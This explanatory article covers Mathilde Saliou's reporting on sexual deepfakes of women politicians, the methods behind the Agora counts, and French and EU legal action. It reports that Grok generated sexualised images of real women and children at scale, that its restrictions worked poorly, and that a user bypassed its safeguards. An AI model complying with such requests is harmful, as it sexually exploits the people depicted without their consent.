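# Mathilde Saliou's reporting on generative AI harms: sexual deepfakes and information pollution

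## Who is Mathilde Saliou, and how does she approach the harms of generative AI?

Mathilde Saliou is a French journalist who covers digital technology and its effects on society. Until the end of October 2026, she wrote for Next, an online technology publication. Her reporting there included the harms of generative AI, which is software that uses patterns learned from training data to produce text, images, sound or video on request.

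One of those harms is the sexual deepfake. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made with software, in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did. A sexual deepfake shows the person naked or in a sexual scene without their consent. Another harm is information pollution, the spread of unreliable or worthless content that makes sound information harder to find. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, someone who fills a website with machine-written recipes to earn advertising money may not care whether readers believe them. Disinformation is a narrower term that covers only false or misleading content spread in order to deceive.

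Saliou usually starts from the person harmed, so the difference between sexual deepfakes and information pollution matters for her work. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim who can in principle go to the police, whereas information pollution does a little damage to everyone who searches the web, and it is hard to imagine any one of them proving their share in court.

### Career

Saliou studied at Sciences Po Paris. AlgorithmWatch's *Mathilde Saliou*, a profile published by a former funder, lists work for The Guardian, the radio station RFI, 20 Minutes, Les Inrocks and Next INpact (now Next). Journalismfund's *Mathilde Saliou*, a short biography, adds the broadcaster Arte and Slate France, and gives her fields as technology, media and equality. In Dataharvest's *Tapping around the blackbox*, a listing for a 2024 conference, she says she studies both how technology affects society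 and how society shapes the technology people build.

In 2023 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, gave Saliou a fellowship in "algorithmic accountability reporting". The four articles on her AlgorithmWatch profile range well beyond generative AI. One is about trans people who run into badly designed databases when they try to update their identity online. Another is about independent musicians, who feel they must now satisfy another algorithm because streaming platforms let listeners save a track before its release. A third is about small towns that can do little when Google's and Waze's navigation apps send heavy traffic down their streets. The fourth, *Fighting in the Dark*, follows Europeans who push back when automated systems contribute to sexual violence against children, deny people their benefits or block an organisation's online presence.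 According to AlgorithmWatch's summary of that article, the people affected often feel helpless, and current laws fail to protect them.

She also writes a free newsletter, *Technoculture*, which some readers choose to pay for. In the November issue, *Quitter Microsoft et se voir irl* (Saliou, 2026), she told subscribers that she had left Next and was editing a documentary. She had also launched a podcast at Next, *Entre la chaise et le clavier* ("between the chair and the keyboard"). Her last guest was Nicolas Vivant, who has spent five years moving the public services of Échirolles, a town of 37,000 people near Grenoble, off software it does not control.

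### The two books

Grasset published Saliou's *Technoféminisme* in 2023. Its thesis is its subtitle, which translates as "how digital technology worsens inequalities". In *Technology imposes a deterministic approach*, an interview with the research magazine of the French telecoms company Orange, Saliou traced the book to 2018, when she began to wonder whether artificial intelligence was sexist. That year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which Saliou cites as proof that common systems recognise the faces of light-skinned men better than those of dark-skinned women. The study tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found a very large gap in errors between the two groups. Google, Microsoft and Facebook then published ethics charters, which she thinks they did to avoid regulation.

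Saliou attributes the inequality in digital technology mostly to who builds and funds it. She told Orange that people living in a patriarchal society made the digital world, so nobody should expect it to be more neutral than the rest of life. She says the leaders of French technology companies and the venture capitalists who fund them are mainly white men, from a social class that can afford expensive training. She gives the historical example of video games, which publishers in the 1980s aimed at young men in Western countries because they were a safe source of income. That commercial choice led to a culture that excluded other people.

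The book starts with online harassment, which Saliou compares to harassment in the street. She stresses its offline effects, which range from depressive symptoms to suicidal tendencies in the most serious cases and, at the extreme, murders by people whom online groups have radicalised. She links the same dynamics to the attacks on the Capitol in Washington and the government buildings in Brasília.

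Saliou's criticism does not make her an opponent of the internet. *Technofeminism*, Constant's summary of her book presentation in Brussels, says digital space could increase the power of minority groups but could also act as a catalyst for the inequalities they suffer. The subtitle's claim that digital technology "worsens" inequalities is hard to establish. Her examples show that old inequalities carry over into digital life and that the result causes harm offline. They do not show that women would be better off on balance without the web, and #MeToo is an obvious reason to doubt it.

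The second book is *L'Envers de la tech* (Les Pérégrines), whose subtitle means "what digital technology does to the world". *Envers* means the wrong side of a piece of cloth, which is hidden when the cloth is worn. She argues that digital technology imposes burdens its users do not see, including the labour of the people who prepare data for AI systems, a subject she took up again at Next.

### Harm as a present problem

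If digital technology is an extension of an unequal society, what AI does to people can already be studied in existing systems. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague is harassing her, and the software has made it easy. Saliou therefore repeatedly asks who is harmed, who profits, and who can obtain redress.

Saliou took the question of profit to a public debate in September 2026 at the Fête de l'Humanité, a left-wing festival near Paris. The debate was about how ad-funded social networks make money from the hatred they host and amplify. She announced it in *On se voit demain ?* (2026), another issue of the newsletter. On redress, she told Orange that one person controls Facebook, which she said more than half of humanity uses, and that the law must be able to change this.

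Her remedies are political and educational, and involve very little engineering. In the Orange interview, she named education, rebuilding links between people with different kinds of expertise, and challenging concentrated power. About a year after the book came out, she gave a talk to April, a French association that promotes free software. In her slides, *Comment rendre le numérique plus inclusif ?* (Saliou, 2024), she again listed education and power, but replaced links between experts with "responsibility". She also described three myths, that digital technology is objective, impartial and neutral. She cited the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and *Gender Shades* against the myth of objectivity, and research on women in free and open-source software against the myth of impartiality.

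In spring 2026, Saliou applied this approach to generative AI when she gave evidence to a commission on "generative AI and vulnerabilities", part of France's Conseil de l'IA et du Numérique (council for AI and digital affairs). She writes that she based her evidence on the research for *Technoféminisme* and on her later work.

### Her view of long-term risk

Saliou is dismissive of warnings that advanced AI might destroy humanity. In early September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Noovo Info, reported the claim that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a marketing ploy. Two days later, Saliou told her subscribers that an "AI-pocalypse" was not the thing to worry about. She wrote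 that she would take such stories seriously if this were not the hundred-and-fiftieth to make the front page, each time prompted by people from the industry that builds the technology.

A working paper on automation and repression by the economists Daron Acemoglu, A. Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr worries her more. In their model, owners of capital choose how much to automate, and more automation brings more profit. Workers live on their wages and can coordinate a revolt, which becomes more likely as inequality grows. Because all owners share the risk of revolt, each ignores how their own automation adds to it, and they automate more than they would want to as a group. In Saliou's account, the state eventually resorts to repression, whether it started out repressive or democratic. Alongside this, she cites a figure from the charity Oxfam that twelve men, nine of them from the American technology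 industry, hold more wealth than 4.1 billion people combined.

She objects to the warnings because of who gives them and how often, which doesn't settle whether they are right. Employees of an AI company may have reasons to exaggerate, but they also see the systems before anyone else does, and someone who resigns has less obvious reason to promote the product. The paper she prefers is also a theoretical model of what follows from certain assumptions about owners, workers and states, not a record of what any government has done. Her position is best read as a ranking of worries, with inequality and state violence at the top, and she presented it as opinion.

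### Two articles from October 2026

On 2 October, in her last month at Next, Saliou published an interview with the sociologist Clément Le Ludec, whose book *Les damnés de la donnée* ("the wretched of data") came out the same day. The headline, *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l'IA nous arrange* ("not seeing the data work that AI needs suits us"), is a remark by Le Ludec (Saliou, 2026). This work is annotation, in which people prepare the data that companies use to build and improve AI systems.

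Le Ludec began in 2018 with a study of people in France who did small online tasks of this kind. Many participants lived on the RSA, the French minimum income benefit, and for them an extra 50 euros a month was more than pocket money. Researchers already knew that Amazon's task platform had moved much English-language annotation to India, but nobody had looked closely at the French equivalent. Le Ludec therefore went to Madagascar to investigate the annotators who serve the French market, and also interviewed the founders of French start-ups. Two of the three questions fit this piece well, since it describes the annotators' conditions, and the beneficiaries are the companies that need their labour and the users who prefer not to think about it. It covers redress less. Le Ludec argues for real recognition of the annotators' expertise, which depends more on their clients than on any court.

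The second article is almost entirely about redress, and its subject does not depend on generative AI. In *Insultée sur LinkedIn, Tara Heuzé-Sarmini doit de nouveau se défendre en urgence*, Saliou (2026) reported on 7 October that the head of an investment company had insulted Heuzé-Sarmini, an entrepreneur who founded a charity against period poverty, in a private LinkedIn message. In late August she complained about it in a public post. He then obtained a civil court order requiring her to take the post down. He had used an emergency procedure, the *référé d'heure à heure*, in a court so far from her home that she could neither attend nor send a lawyer in time.

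She appealed, and her lawyer told Next that the hearing was set for 15 October. But late on Friday 2 October, her side learned that the man's lawyers wanted the appeal struck out, and that a court in Douai would hear the matter the following Monday at 2 p.m. Saliou frames the wider legal question as whether canvassing campaigns through a social network's private messages count as private life. If they do, a woman who publishes an insult she received this way may be the one at fault. Saliou's interest in the case makes sense only if she follows the person and their means of defence, whatever the technology.

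### Next, and how far to trust each kind of article

Next describes itself as an independent outlet backed by a company called moji, which it says secures its finances and editorial freedom without outside advertisers. It also sells premium subscriptions. This arrangement, as Next describes it, is relevant because the newsroom reports on websites that chase advertising money and has less need to chase it itself.

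Saliou writes several kinds of article, there and elsewhere, and they are not equally reliable. The LinkedIn article is a news report with dates and named parties, but the claim that notice of the Douai hearing came late is from Heuzé-Sarmini and her representatives. Its tone is also not neutral, since the line under the headline calls the man a *relou*, slang for a pest. The Le Ludec interview is good evidence of what Le Ludec found and thinks. Saliou chose the questions but did not do the fieldwork in Madagascar.

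Saliou's newsletters are essays in which she takes sides. In *Il faut qu’on parle de violence* (2026), she describes marching in Paris on 17 October in support of protesting school students, and condemns police violence. She found the march good-natured and saw officers at only one crossroads. But she explains that she joined halfway along and left early to avoid them, so her experience is weak evidence of what happened during the rest of the day.

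Journalists can report figures they didn't produce, so it also matters who produced the count of European women parliamentarians in Saliou's coverage of sexual deepfakes. Bylines matter too, because her former colleague Jean-Marc Manach did Next's large investigation of AI-generated news sites. These sites present themselves as news, but generative AI writes all or part of their articles.

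## What has she reported about sexual deepfakes of women?

On 5 October 2026, Saliou reported that pornographic deepfakes had targeted 138 women and nine men in the national parliaments of the European Union. The 138 women make up 7.3% of the women in these parliaments and come from 22 of the 27 member states. Her article, *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* (Saliou, 2026), cites a count by Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank that works on digital change and democracy.

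Saliou also reports that women faced 33 times the risk that men did, that prominent politicians were more exposed than others, and that laws against sexual deepfakes, like those in France and Italy, seemed to make no difference. Her French example is Emma Fourreau of La France Insoumise, who complained in July that accounts belonging to political opponents had used AI to manipulate her image. Fourreau is not one of the 138, because she sits in the European Parliament, which Agora left out of this count.

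### How Agora searched

Benjamin Shultz, a doctoral researcher with a fellowship at Agora, carried out the study, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026). He began with 160 websites known for pornographic deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities, or intrusive candid photographs of women in public life. He used a Google tool to build eight search engines, each covering only 20 of these sites. Between 16 and 20 July, he searched them for the names of 5,872 sitting parliamentarians, 94.4% of the members of lower and single-chamber houses. He excluded non-binary members and independents because there were too few of them for the statistical analysis.

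Only 36 of the sites produced a result. Some sites might generate a page for any name, so Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven returned results, and those happened to be the names of real adult performers. This is good evidence that the sites had singled out the politicians, but searching by name can also produce false matches when a politician shares a name with a performer.

Shultz then sorted the results by type. In the most serious cases, a fake sexual image of the member was live on the site. Other members appeared on what he calls "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a nudification tool, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), several of these pages rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media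 accounts. Shultz also included requests for images of a named politician, and records that remained in Google's index after a page disappeared or the authorities seized the site.

Shultz included all of these in the total, which he describes as people "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. He also defined depiction fairly broadly, counting a handful of images that someone may have made with ordinary photo-editing software and one downloadable AI model of a politician's likeness.

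In *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026), an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, Carla Rochel reported that the search led directly to fake images or videos in only 38 of the 147 cases, about a quarter. Tech Times UK also gives the figure of 38 but says everyone else was found on gateway pages. That can't be right, because Shultz found eight of the nine men only as leftover search records. At most one of the 38 was therefore a man, so 37 or 38 women had a fake sexual image of themselves online that July, about 2% of the women in these parliaments.

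In her first paragraph, Saliou carefully writes of images that are manipulated "or associated with" deepfakes. Her headline omits this distinction, and further down she again calls all 138 women victims of image manipulation. A woman whose official portrait appears next to a link to a nudification tool has a serious grievance, but a reader of the headline would assume that a fake of her exists, which nobody has shown.

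### What the figures support

As a rough check, if 138 women are 7.3% of the total, the study included about 1,890 women (138 ÷ 0.073), which leaves about 3,980 men. Nine men out of 3,980 is 0.23%, so women were about 32 times as likely to appear. Shultz arrived at 33 after adjusting for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law. The adjustment barely changed the figure, so differences in age, for example, don't explain the gap.

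The "33" is still less exact than it looks, because it depends on only nine men. With twelve, the simple ratio would drop to about 24. But women are clearly targeted more often than men. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit, ran a similar search for members of the US Congress on 11 deepfake sites and found that women were 70 times as likely as men to be targets, as The Markup (2024) reported.

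A search of known sites gives a minimum because almost everything it misses would add to the total. Shultz could not find images posted without the woman's name, or those on sites outside his list, in private groups, on pages Google had not indexed, or on their makers' computers. He thinks much of the activity has moved out of sight since the authorities began closing the best-known sites.

In a second search, for *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), Agora checked all 720 members of the European Parliament against 200 sites in late September. It found 46 women and four men. That was about one in six of the women, compared with one in fourteen in the national parliaments, though the longer list of sites may account for some of the difference. Only eight of the 50, all women, had live fake images.

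The figure of 38 is a minimum for politicians with fakes online, but 147 is a minimum only for the looser category of association and could overstate how many politicians have ever been the subject of a fake. Shultz and colleagues acknowledge that some leftover search records may point to content that never existed, for instance because a site used a politician's name to attract visitors from Google.

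Neither number measures how many images there are or how many people have seen them. A woman counts once whether there is one obscure picture of her or thousands. The search for members of Congress, for example, turned up 26 members but more than 35,000 mentions, an average of about 1,350 each. In an essay for the European Digital Media Observatory, also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz concedes that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

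The finding about national laws, which Saliou passes on, is the weakest of the main results. In the same essay, Shultz describes preliminary results from another of his studies, which covered about 2,200 parliamentarians in eight democracies. In that study, politicians in countries with explicit laws were noticeably less likely to appear on deepfake sites, and seniority predicted little. The EU count reversed both results. Shultz attributes the new finding on laws to poor enforcement, which is plausible, but 147 people across 22 countries is an average of fewer than seven per country, too few to judge any single law or rank the countries. The sites are also often abroad, and a parliament may pass a law because its members have already been targeted.

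### Grok and the problem of counting images

The largest measured episode happened on X, a mainstream social network, so a search of specialist sites would mostly miss it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users in public. From late December 2025, users flooded that account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok complied on a huge scale. Several groups tried to measure the result in January 2026, but each counted something different, so their figures are easy to confuse.

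Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored the account for 24 hours. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, or about 161,000 over the day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, studied more than 20,000 images generated by Grok and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% presented as women. Multiplying the two figures gives about 43% of all the images. The category is based on clothing, not consent, so it would include a picture of an invented person in a bikini, which isn't a deepfake.

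In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), The New York Times estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it had made about three million sexualised images in total, including 23,000 of children.

The two totals don't contradict each other, because the lower one is a minimum that covers only women, while the higher one isn't limited to women. Conger and colleagues write that the Center's data also support the lower total. Children account for less than 2% of the 1.2 million difference, so most of it must come from images of men, a broader definition of "sexualised", or the estimation itself. A sampling error of three percentage points, scaled up to four million images, would change the total by 120,000.

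At Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have needed about 11 days to produce 1.8 million images and almost 19 to produce three million. Both totals are believable, because the surge began in late December and the Times published on 22 January. Neither total shows how many women were depicted, since one woman may appear in hundreds of images if a group of users targeted her.

The share of targets who are women varies with the method but is always high. Shultz cites later research in which AI Forensics estimated that 95% of attempts to sexualise a picture with freely available image-editing models targeted women. According to Shultz, many nudification tools don't work on pictures of men, because of their training data, which may partly explain the high share.

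### What the images do to the women in them

Saliou writes that sexual deepfakes can be used to damage a reputation or as part of a harassment campaign. She sees the software as extending an older abuse. Similarly, Centre Hubertine Auclert's *Deepfakes à caractère sexuel*, a French guide for people who support victims, treats these deepfakes as a form of sexist violence.

Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who turned up in Agora's searches, told the news agency APA that "we were undressed against our will" (Rochel quotes her in German). Suzanne Kröger, a Dutch politician who also turned up, told reporters that the findings were deeply disturbing but that politicians were only a fraction of the women affected. Tech Times UK reports that the researchers think even a dead search result can hurt a woman's reputation and remind her that the material once existed.

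A June 2026 French survey of online sexual violence includes victims who don't hold office. Of its 2,136 respondents, 1,209 (57%) were victims. That percentage can't be applied to the French population, because victims are more likely to answer a questionnaire about such violence, and campaigners and support groups tend to reach them first. The survey can be informative about what victims experience, but a rate for the whole population would need a random sample.

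### Do sexual deepfakes push women out of public life?

Many people who work on the subject believe that sexual deepfakes discourage women from taking part in public life. The headline of *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa* (Martínez Collado, 2026), in the Spanish newspaper Público, includes the remark that the images are "a way of disciplining us all". In an open letter, 119 members of the European Parliament wrote that any young woman considering a political career must now reckon with becoming a target. Shultz goes further, writing that deepfakes have driven many victims out of public life or their careers, but he gives no figures.

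The most direct evidence comes from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence. According to Shultz and colleagues, 22% of women in politics who had experienced such violence had considered leaving political work completely. The figure doesn't show how many left, and it doesn't isolate the effect of deepfakes, because "digital violence" also covers threats and insults.

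Late in 2025, UN Women surveyed more than 640 women in public roles in 119 countries. Euronews (2026) reports that 6%, or only about 40 women, had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images. 27% had received unwanted sexual advances or intimate images, and 12% had their personal images shared without consent. The study concluded that the attacks were often coordinated and meant to silence women. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) also describes sexualised attacks as designed to deter women from taking part. Both claims are about the attackers' aims, which the attacks may not achieve.

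Older evidence suggests that some women put up with the abuse and stay in politics. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, a study of fake intimate images of public officials, quotes women parliamentarians from a 2016 survey who had come to see harassment as normal. One said, "You have to get used to it." Those interviews took place before nudification tools were widely available, so generative AI can't account for all the pressure on women in politics.

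Saliou returned to the question in *Quand la cyberviolence produit des effets politiques concrets* (Saliou, 2026), which Next published on 2 November, just after she left the publication. The article relays a report by the association Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement ("feminists against cyberbullying"), which argues that online violence has political effects because it changes the conditions under which people take part in public life. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that women leave public life. A politician who keeps her seat but stops posting photographs, or avoids a subject that brings abuse, has still lost something, though a count of resignations would not include her.

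Agora's search could also have missed a real effect because it covered only sitting members. It left out any woman who resigned after someone circulated a fake of her, or who decided never to stand. The link with seniority doesn't help much either, because ministers and party leaders may attract more deepfakes by being better known, and they are by definition women who stayed. A fairer test would follow the women Agora identified through the next elections and compare the share who stand again with the share among women of similar rank whose names did not turn up.

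## What have prosecutors, lawmakers and platforms done about sexual deepfakes?

Saliou reported that the French and Italian laws seemed to make no difference to the risk of sexual deepfakes. Both laws were still new when Agora searched in July 2026, as the French offence dated from May 2024 and the Italian one from October 2025. Passing a law also doesn't remove fakes that were already online, such as those uploaded in 2021.

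These laws mainly punish people who publish fakes. Saliou had argued earlier that the law must be able to restrain whoever controls a large platform, which would require action against companies. Prosecutors and EU lawmakers attempted some action of this kind in 2026.

### The French offence

The SREN law of 21 May 2024, a broad law on online security and regulation, added Article 226-8-1 to the French Penal Code. Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to courts and prosecutors, explains how the article works. A prosecutor must prove that the content is sexual, that it uses the image or words of a real person, that the accused showed it to the public or to a third party, and that the person depicted did not consent. The article covers both ordinary montages and algorithm-generated content, and it doesn't require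 proof that the accused wanted to humiliate the person depicted.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if the accused published the fake online. A court can also suspend the accounts used for the offence for up to six months, or a year for a repeat offender. A platform that doesn't block a suspended account risks a fine of €75,000.

French prosecutors could already use an older offence, article 226-8, against sexual deepfakes. But that article doesn't apply when a montage is obviously fake or its publisher says it is. This is a large gap, because some sites advertise their pictures as fakes. The new article removes that defence for sexual content, but only for acts committed since 23 May 2024.

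Under article 226-8-1, making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it is not an offence, but sending it to even one friend is. Covering private messages matters because much of the sharing is private. In the June 2026 French survey of online sexual violence, 66% of victims of mass sharing said it took place through private messages, according to Centre Hubertine Auclert's *Décryptage n°12*. The figure covers real intimate images as well as deepfakes.

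Bill no. 1088 in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, would extend the article to creation and production. It would also set a penalty of seven years in prison and a €350,000 fine for making or sharing a sexual deepfake of a minor. The argument for criminalising creation is that a woman may fear a file on someone's phone long before he sends it, and prosecuting him after he sends it is too late to protect her. But the police would rarely learn of a file that nobody shared, and they would have to search private devices to look for one. The change would probably help most when investigators find the images while looking into something else.

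A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires other EU countries to criminalise at least some sexual deepfakes by June 2027. The offence it requires is narrower than the French one. It covers only fakes that someone makes accessible to the public, and only if serious harm to the person depicted is likely.

### The Paris case against X

The French case against X began with a complaint about its algorithms and expanded to include sexual deepfakes a year later. In January 2025, Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained to the Paris prosecutor that X might be distorting what its users saw. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that July into suspected tampering with the platform's systems and fraudulent extraction of data. X called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm. In November, prosecutors expanded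 the investigation to include Grok posts that denied facts about the Holocaust.

Grok began undressing women in images in late December. Within days, the prosecutors widened the existing investigation to cover the sexual deepfakes, *France* reported on 2 January (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, 2026). On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political theatre, and Musk called it a political attack.

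Musk did not attend on 20 April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). On 7 May the Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor's office, announced that it had opened a judicial investigation the day before, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation.

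A judge can place someone under formal investigation, or *mise en examen*, only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. The person then gains rights such as access to the case file. This status is neither a charge nor a conviction, and the judge can still drop the case when the investigation ends instead of sending it to trial. If Musk and the others ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

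The announcement lists nine groups of alleged offences. One is the online distribution of sexual deepfakes without consent, and another includes complicity in possessing sexual images of minors. Most of the others concern personal data, the secrecy of correspondence, the workings of X's systems and the denial of crimes against humanity. A court could therefore convict on offences unrelated to Grok's images, or acquit on all of those unrelated offences.

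All nine are allegations. Several groups measured the volume of Grok's images, so it isn't seriously in doubt, but it doesn't settle who is criminally responsible. X can argue that its users requested the images. The prosecutor can answer that users only type a request, while Grok makes the picture and posts it from its own account. On an ordinary social network, people upload their own files. Whether that difference makes X criminally responsible is probably the hardest legal question in the case.

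Prosecutors were still pressing in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reported that Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, called for this in a book due out on 2 September, which suggests that the judges had not yet done it. The book itself is not evidence against Musk, because it repeats a request her office made in May.

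### The CFake prosecution

The case against the suspected administrator of CFake, a sexual deepfake website, moved much faster. The US Department of Justice alerted Paris on 5 May 2026 and passed on a server it had seized. French gendarmes arrested a 47-year-old IT worker in Nice on 10 June. Two days later, American authorities seized the site, and the Parquet de Paris (2026) brought the man before the court and asked that he be detained until trial.

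According to the prosecutor, the site opened in 2007 and held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 victims. It had 200,000 user accounts and almost four million views a month. Investigators seized about €48,500 in cryptocurrency, which the prosecutor describes as income from advertising on the site.

OECD's *Administrator of Global Deepfake Porn Site Faces Trial in Paris* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is probably wrong to describe the whole collection as AI-generated. The site opened about ten years before deepfake software became available, so many of its older pictures must be ordinary montages. French law treats montages and deepfakes alike, but the 300,000 images shouldn't be used to measure what generative AI has done.

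The prosecutor's figures suggest that users or administrators added about 50 items a day between 23 May 2024, when the new offence took effect, and the seizure. That is roughly 37,500 items, or about 12% of the total. The defence could argue that the offence does not cover earlier uploads, although the site kept showing them after that date.

The man was due before the Paris criminal court on 7 July, charged with complicity in distributing deepfakes and with running a platform that enables illegal transactions. The first charge carries up to three years in prison when the distribution is online. The second carries up to seven years and a €500,000 fine, under a law that dates from January 2023 and wasn't written for deepfakes. Prosecutors in the X case allege an organised-gang version of this second offence.

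CFake was an easier target for prosecutors than X. They had a decisive tip from the United States, a server, a suspect living in France, and a site that existed to show these images. Saliou's remark about ineffective laws applies better to cases without those advantages, where a victim must first find out who made the picture.

### The EU ban on AI that undresses people

On 7 May, the day the Paris prosecutor announced the judicial investigation, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images, video or sound of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The agreement adds these systems to the short list of uses already prohibited by the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

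A company may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make such content. The ban also covers general image generators whose makers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. This second part matters most for products like Grok, which xAI built for other purposes. Much will depend on what counts as "reasonable". A determined user can get around almost any filter, so a single fake nude can't prove a breach, but a company whose system produces one in response to a basic request has a much weaker defence.

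The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it to themselves is therefore outside both the EU ban and the French offence, unless the image shows a child. The ban should make such tools harder to obtain, at least from companies with a presence in Europe. It will have less effect on a model already on someone's computer or an anonymously owned site outside Europe.

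Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum French criminal fine for a company that publishes a sexual deepfake online is much lower, at €375,000, which already includes the Penal Code's usual fivefold increase for companies.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the duties of online platforms. It relies on national and other EU law to determine whether sexual deepfakes are illegal. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content and must deal with the reports. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and Instagram, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The law names gender-based violence as one of those risks.

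This means a victim can ask for a picture's removal without identifying its maker, and a platform can be in breach before anyone has proved who made the image. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms on these risks, while Arcom, the French broadcasting and online regulator, coordinates enforcement in France. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. However, the platform rules don't generally cover private messages, where most victims of mass sharing in the French survey said the sharing took place.

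On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before making its functions available in the EU. It was concerned about manipulated sexual images, including some that might amount to child sexual abuse material. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before over its paid blue ticks, its advertising database and researchers' access to data, not over sexual deepfakes.

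### What X did about Grok

Until early January, any X user could tag Grok in a post to request or edit an image, according to AFP's *How AI ‘deepfakes’ became Elon Musk’s latest scandal* (2026). X's first restriction was to limit this to paying subscribers. The British government objected that the company had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. A payment record may help the police identify a user, but it doesn't prevent the user from creating the image.

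In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. X said it had no tolerance for non-consensual nudity or child sexual exploitation. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and treated much of the criticism as an attack on free speech.

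The restrictions worked poorly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June, Wired journalists found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's own website. That is far fewer than the millions of images estimated for January, so output may have fallen sharply, but xAI was still hosting material it had promised to prevent. In documents for its stock market flotation, SpaceX, which owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

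In July, xAI filed two lawsuits of its own. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported that the company had sued a user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. Two weeks later, Rochefort (2026), in *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder*, reported that xAI was suing an American state on free-speech grounds over its law against generating undressed images without consent. Both lawsuits are consistent with the view that the user, not the maker of the tool, should be held responsible for an image. The EU has now rejected that view by imposing duties on the maker as well.

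### Hugging Face and Meta

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and tools, so it often hosts other people's software. In *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, Loupia (2026) reported on 30 July that AI Forensics had tested nine of Hugging Face's most popular image-editing tools, a small sample of what the platform hosts. Seven produced a fake nude in response to a basic request.

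The Developpez.com article *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel* reports that 73% of requests were sexual. That figure may include requests for sexual pictures of invented characters, so it doesn't show how many requests concerned real people.

Hugging Face's published rules already forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, so the test suggests a failure of enforcement more than a missing rule. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content. The new EU ban also raises the question of whether the developer of such a tool, the platform that runs it, or both must provide the safeguards.

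The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found that Meta had approved and shown hundreds of advertisements for nudification apps on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. Some of the advertisements used photographs of real teenagers and children, according to *Voici l'IA que les hommes utilisent vraiment*, another Developpez.com article. Meta says that its rules prohibit these advertisements and that their makers keep changing tactics to evade its checks. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of repeatedly evading them.

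Evasion may reasonably explain why Meta misses some advertisements. It is a weaker excuse for advertisements than for ordinary posts, because Meta reviews advertisements before showing them and charges for each one.

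## What has she and Next reported about AI-generated content in French-language news?

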